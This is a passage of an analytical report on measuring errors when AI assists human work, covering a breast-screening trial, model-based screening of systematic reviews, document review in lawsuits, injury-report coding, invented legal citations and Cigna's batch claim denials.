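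A much larger British trial, EDITH, will also count women whose scans the AI cannot read. It plans to include 660,000 women and compare three processes: the usual two readers, one reader with AI as the second, and AI that sorts scans much as in MASAI. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes the design. Each clinic day is randomly assigned one of the processes, and women whose scans the AI cannot read stay in that day's group. The researchers will treat one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain and allow at most two extra recalls per 1,000. AITIC's process, with about seven, would have exceeded that limit as well. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced in November 2026 that the first of 30 sites had started recruiting, so there are no results yet.

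### What carries over to other work

Screening repeats one narrow task, since most women have the same four pictures taken and readers answer the same question about each. Invoice handling and data entry can come close to that. But even this task changes over time. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI alongside live screening in London, without letting it affect care, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off using scans from 2016, but the scans had changed by 2023, so they had to set it again after about two weeks. In Scotland, de Vries and colleagues had the clinic pause changes to its X-ray machines during the study, but few offices could keep their documents constant in the same way.

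In screening, later events also show whether the readers were right, even if nobody audits them. Further tests show whether a recalled woman has cancer, and most dangerous cancers that the readers missed eventually cause symptoms. Some office errors come to light similarly, such as when an underpaid supplier complains. But an overpaid supplier may keep quiet, and a wrong contract value can sit in a database for years. A company has to use blind samples to look for errors that stay hidden.

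Any organisation can measure its present process before changing it, and most could run a trial like AITIC's. Suppose a company's clerks leave 3% of contract values wrong, and it wants to show that a hybrid process is at most one percentage point worse. If the two processes are equally good, the company needs about 4,600 contracts for each process, in separate groups, to have an 80% chance of showing this. If it puts the same contracts through both processes, and half the errors each process makes are also made by the other, it needs about 2,400. With only 1,000 contracts put through both, it would have to accept a margin of about 1.5 points.

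The labour savings carry over less well. MASAI cut reading by 44%, mostly by dropping a second reader. A company with one clerk has no second reader to drop, so it can save that much only by releasing results that nobody checks, as AITIC did.

Time is another obstacle. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. In PRAIM, the AI changed three times in less than two years of data collection. A company that switches to a new general-purpose model every few months can't wait five years for evidence about the old one, so it would have to rely on smaller tests that it can repeat after each change.

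## Document and case work, where some reviews held and others failed

Some office work already has tests that an organisation can repeat within weeks. Medical researchers, litigators and government statisticians sort large amounts of text, and each field has a way to estimate what the sorting misses. Lawyers' citations and insurance claims show how review can fail when a professional signs the result but hardly checks it.

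### Screening research papers

A systematic review collects every study on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes. A database search may return thousands of papers, and usually two people read each title and abstract to decide which papers deserve a full reading. A study they reject at this stage is normally left out of the review. Researchers who automate this screening therefore usually aim to find at least 95% of the relevant studies. The share found is called recall.

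People don't always reach that target themselves. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports that human sensitivity in abstract screening is 86.6% and that language models match this, though people are better at rejecting irrelevant papers.

*Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes two ways to combine a person's screening decisions with a model's. Reviewers can keep a paper if either selects it, which raises recall, or only if both do, which leaves fewer papers to read. If each finds 86.6% of the relevant studies and their misses are independent, the first rule finds 98% and the second 75%. But if the model misses half of the studies that the person misses, the first rule finds only 93%. To reach a 95% target under that rule, the model must find at least 63% of the studies the person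 misses, and its overall recall doesn't show whether it does.

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models against human decisions in five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found between 90% and 100% of the relevant studies, and each fell below 95% in at least one review. They would have cut the amount of reading by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 saved the most reading but never found more than 88.9% of the relevant studies.

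Even a perfect score in a small review is weak evidence of high recall. One of the five reviews had 20 eligible studies, and finding all 20 would show with 95% confidence only that recall is above 86%. As with the clean checks described earlier, showing recall above 95% with the same confidence takes at least 59 eligible studies and no misses. Only one of the five reviews had that many.

In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model for one review. On 8,277 papers, it agreed with the human coder 86.4% of the time and found 91.18% of the relevant papers. These rates imply that only 34 papers were relevant and the model missed three. As in breast screening, overall agreement is a poor measure, since rejecting every paper would have agreed with the coder 99.6% of the time. The model gave the same answers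 on every run, so running it again would not have found the three it missed.

Other researchers have included people in the screening process. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* found that two versions of Llama had a recall of only 67.5% and 80%, and concluded that neither could safely reject papers alone, so people settled disagreements and doubtful cases. In *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet discarded papers with clearly unrelated titles and sorted the remaining abstracts into five levels of relevance. A person then read the titles on levels two and three and the full abstracts on levels four and five. In validation, this process met the target by finding every relevant paper and excluding about 84% of the irrelevant ones at each step.

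Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) propose accepting a label only when ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give it (*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*). Mistakes that all three share would still get through. Most published results also describe old models, as *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance* points out, so a team should test its own model on its own question.

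### Searching documents in a lawsuit

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, and a company may have a million emails to search. Lawyers label some of them, software learns from the labels and ranks the rest, and the lawyers set aside the low-ranked documents unread. They then read a random sample of those unread documents to estimate what they missed, much as a factory inspector checks a batch by acceptance sampling.

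The result is easy to misread because lawyers can miss many relevant documents even when almost everything they discard is irrelevant. Suppose they found 20,000 relevant documents and discarded 900,000 others, and 15 of 1,500 sampled discards turn out to be relevant. At that rate of 1%, the discard pile contains about 9,000 relevant documents, so the lawyers found only about 69% of the total. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 80%. To show that they had found 95%, they would need a sample of about 2,560 discards with no relevant documents.

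An early example is *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a lawsuit over aircraft hangars that collapsed under snow. The defendants proposed to use software to find at least 75% of the relevant documents, and in 2012 a Virginia judge allowed it over the other side's objections. The software selected about 173,000 documents. The defendants' own samples suggested that about 80% of these were relevant, as were 2.9% of the roughly 1.1 million discards. By these estimates, the defendants found about 138,000 relevant documents and missed about 32,000, a recall of 81%, which met their standard.

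The law requires a reasonable search at a proportionate cost, not a complete one, so a 75% target can be acceptable even though the target in medical research is 95%. Without a sample to check their search, lawyers can find far fewer relevant documents than they think. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test in which lawyers searched about 40,000 documents by keyword and believed they had found 75% of the relevant ones. Samples of the remaining documents showed that they had found about 20%.

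The people who read the sample should work blind, like the auditor described earlier, especially since their client may prefer to hear that the discards are irrelevant. Mixing the sampled documents with others would hide where they came from. The sample must cover everything the lawyers dropped, including documents that a keyword search removed before the software ranked anything.

### Coding injury reports

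The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes figures on workplace injuries, based on short descriptions from employers. Each case needs codes for details such as the worker's occupation, the injury and its cause. Staff assigned every code until 2014. Since then, software has assigned a code when its confidence exceeds a cut-off, and staff have assigned the rest.

Alexander Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how the agency compared the software with the existing human process, which already included regional reviewers, national reviewers and automatic rules. A panel of experts recoded 1,000 cases to provide reference answers for the comparison.

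| Code | Software right | Human process right |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| Nature of injury | 88.2% | 82.0% |
| Part of body | 87.4% | 84.6% |
| Event | 61.7% | 52.2% |
| Source of injury | 65.8% | 62.7% |

The software did better on all five, although it had learned from codes that people had assigned. One likely reason is that many human mistakes are scattered, so they partly cancel out over a large number of examples.

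The agency chose the cut-off by testing every confidence level. For each one, it combined the software's codes above the cut-off with the human codes below it and compared the result with the experts' answers. It looked for the cut-off that made the combined codes most accurate, and that cut-off determined how much of the coding the software did. The accuracy measured at that cut-off is probably slightly too high, because the agency used the same 1,000 cases to choose the cut-off and to measure its accuracy.

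The agency expanded the system gradually. In 2014, the software assigned only occupation codes, and just 26% of those. By 2019, it assigned about 85% of all codes. In 2020, staff coded every case that mentioned covid, because such cases were new and common, and the automated share fell. After the agency added covid cases to the training data, the share rose to about 92%.

When the agency adopted a new classification of injuries in survey year 2023, the software's share of nature-of-injury codes dropped from 95% to 72%, according to the agency's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025). Its share of occupation codes, which use a separate classification, rose from 83% to 89%. These shares don't show how accurate the codes are, so Measure also recommends holding back a sample of cases to keep testing the software.

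### Invented citations in court

Courts accept no invented citations, and this standard is hard to meet even when an AI rarely makes mistakes. If an AI gets each citation right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a brief with 60 citations has a 45% chance of containing at least one bad citation.

Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. It held 1,398 cases in May 2026. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) gives the total on 10 October as 2,184, including 1,492 from American courts. The American decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. People representing themselves account for more of the American cases than lawyers do. These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers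 wrote with AI or how many inventions went unnoticed.

A person can work on a draft for hours without checking it properly. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), before the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, a lawyer's staff had used CoCounsel, a legal AI tool, to draft a brief, and the lawyer then spent six hours on it. The brief still misdescribed two rulings and included three quotations that appeared in none of the authorities it cited. Those authorities were real, so checking only that they existed would not have revealed the errors. The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from it and referred him for possible discipline. The defendant had to wait for a new lawyer to start the briefs again.

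Extra signatures don't make a legal brief more reliable if each signer assumes that someone else has read the cases. In a Kansas patent case, five lawyers signed a brief with invented citations. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *Kansas judge fines attorneys over AI-generated court brief* (2026), one of them had taken citations from ChatGPT without checking them. The most junior lawyer's supervisors neither expected him to check that colleague's work nor told him to.

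Additional AI checks can fail too. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer said he had run the brief through AI tools three times, but admitted he had never fully checked the citations himself. The judge didn't believe all of his account, and she entered judgment against his client after more false citations appeared in later filings. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that in October the court also awarded $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had reported the errors.

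The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk spotted invented quotations in a first draft, but the attempt to correct them failed. The lawyer asked Claude to fix the quotations and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations.

The catch rate decided the outcome in these cases, and it was close to zero because nobody compared the final text with its sources. A lawyer can easily do this by opening each cited case and searching for the quoted words. At three minutes each, 60 citations would take three hours. Reading enough of a case to confirm that it supports the argument takes longer.

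### Denials signed in seconds

The American insurer Cigna has used a system called PxDx, which compares the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments the company accepts for it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that company doctors signed the resulting denials in batches without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

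Cigna called the description incorrect and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. The system is much simpler than a language model, and Cigna (2025) denies in its court filing that PxDx is an algorithm at all. But the weakness ProPublica describes doesn't depend on the technology. Nobody can review a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have caught almost none of the list's errors, and the denials were about as accurate as the list alone.

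One patient, himself a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay and rejected his first appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. A company document estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a denial. If a tenth of the 300,000 denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, 28,500 wrong denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. The monthly scorecards that ProPublica describes counted how many cases Cigna's doctors handled rather than how many they decided correctly.

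Patients sued Cigna in 2023, and a federal court in California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to MLex's *Cigna must face trimmed US case over use of AI* (2025), the surviving claim is that Cigna broke the terms of its plans by leaving medical decisions to an algorithm, PxDx. The court has not decided whether that is true. It dismissed this claim for three patients because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not handled their cases and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Law's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes the same difficulty in other lawsuits, since patients can rarely see how an insurer reached its decision.

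States have also tightened their laws. California already required a qualified professional to make denials on medical grounds, and since January 2025 it has barred AI tools from making them. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical denial individually and use independent judgment. These rules forbid signing batches of denials unread, but neither state sets a minimum review time or a maximum error rate, so a doctor could still approve each denial after a glance at the file.

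### What the measured processes had in common

In the three sorting tasks, people checked material that nobody would otherwise have read again, such as rejected abstracts, discarded emails and codes assigned by software. They compared the sorting decisions with the judgment of people who knew the subject, and could use the results to change the process. The statistical agency set its cut-off this way, and the researchers who found a recall of 80% kept people reviewing the doubtful papers. The lawyers and Cigna's doctors had no such measurement of errors. Judges, opposing lawyers and patients found the errors after the brief was filed or the denial was sent.

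A process can be measured and still be inaccurate, as the screening models that missed 95% show. The figures also have to describe the same process. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (Babaeipour, Charest and Wright, 2026) reports that an AI system extracted information from clinical-trial plans with 87.8% accuracy, and that staff worked at least 40% faster with AI help. But the staff used an older version that scored 69.6%, so the results don't show how fast or accurate people would be with the new one.

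Five cases are too few to prove that measurement made the difference. The sorting tasks involve making the same decision thousands of times, so they are easier to sample than legal arguments. Organisations that measure and publish their errors may also be more careful in other ways. Incentives also differed. A statistical agency gains nothing from a wrong code, whereas Cigna saved money on a denial, right or wrong, and a lawyer who skipped the check saved hours.
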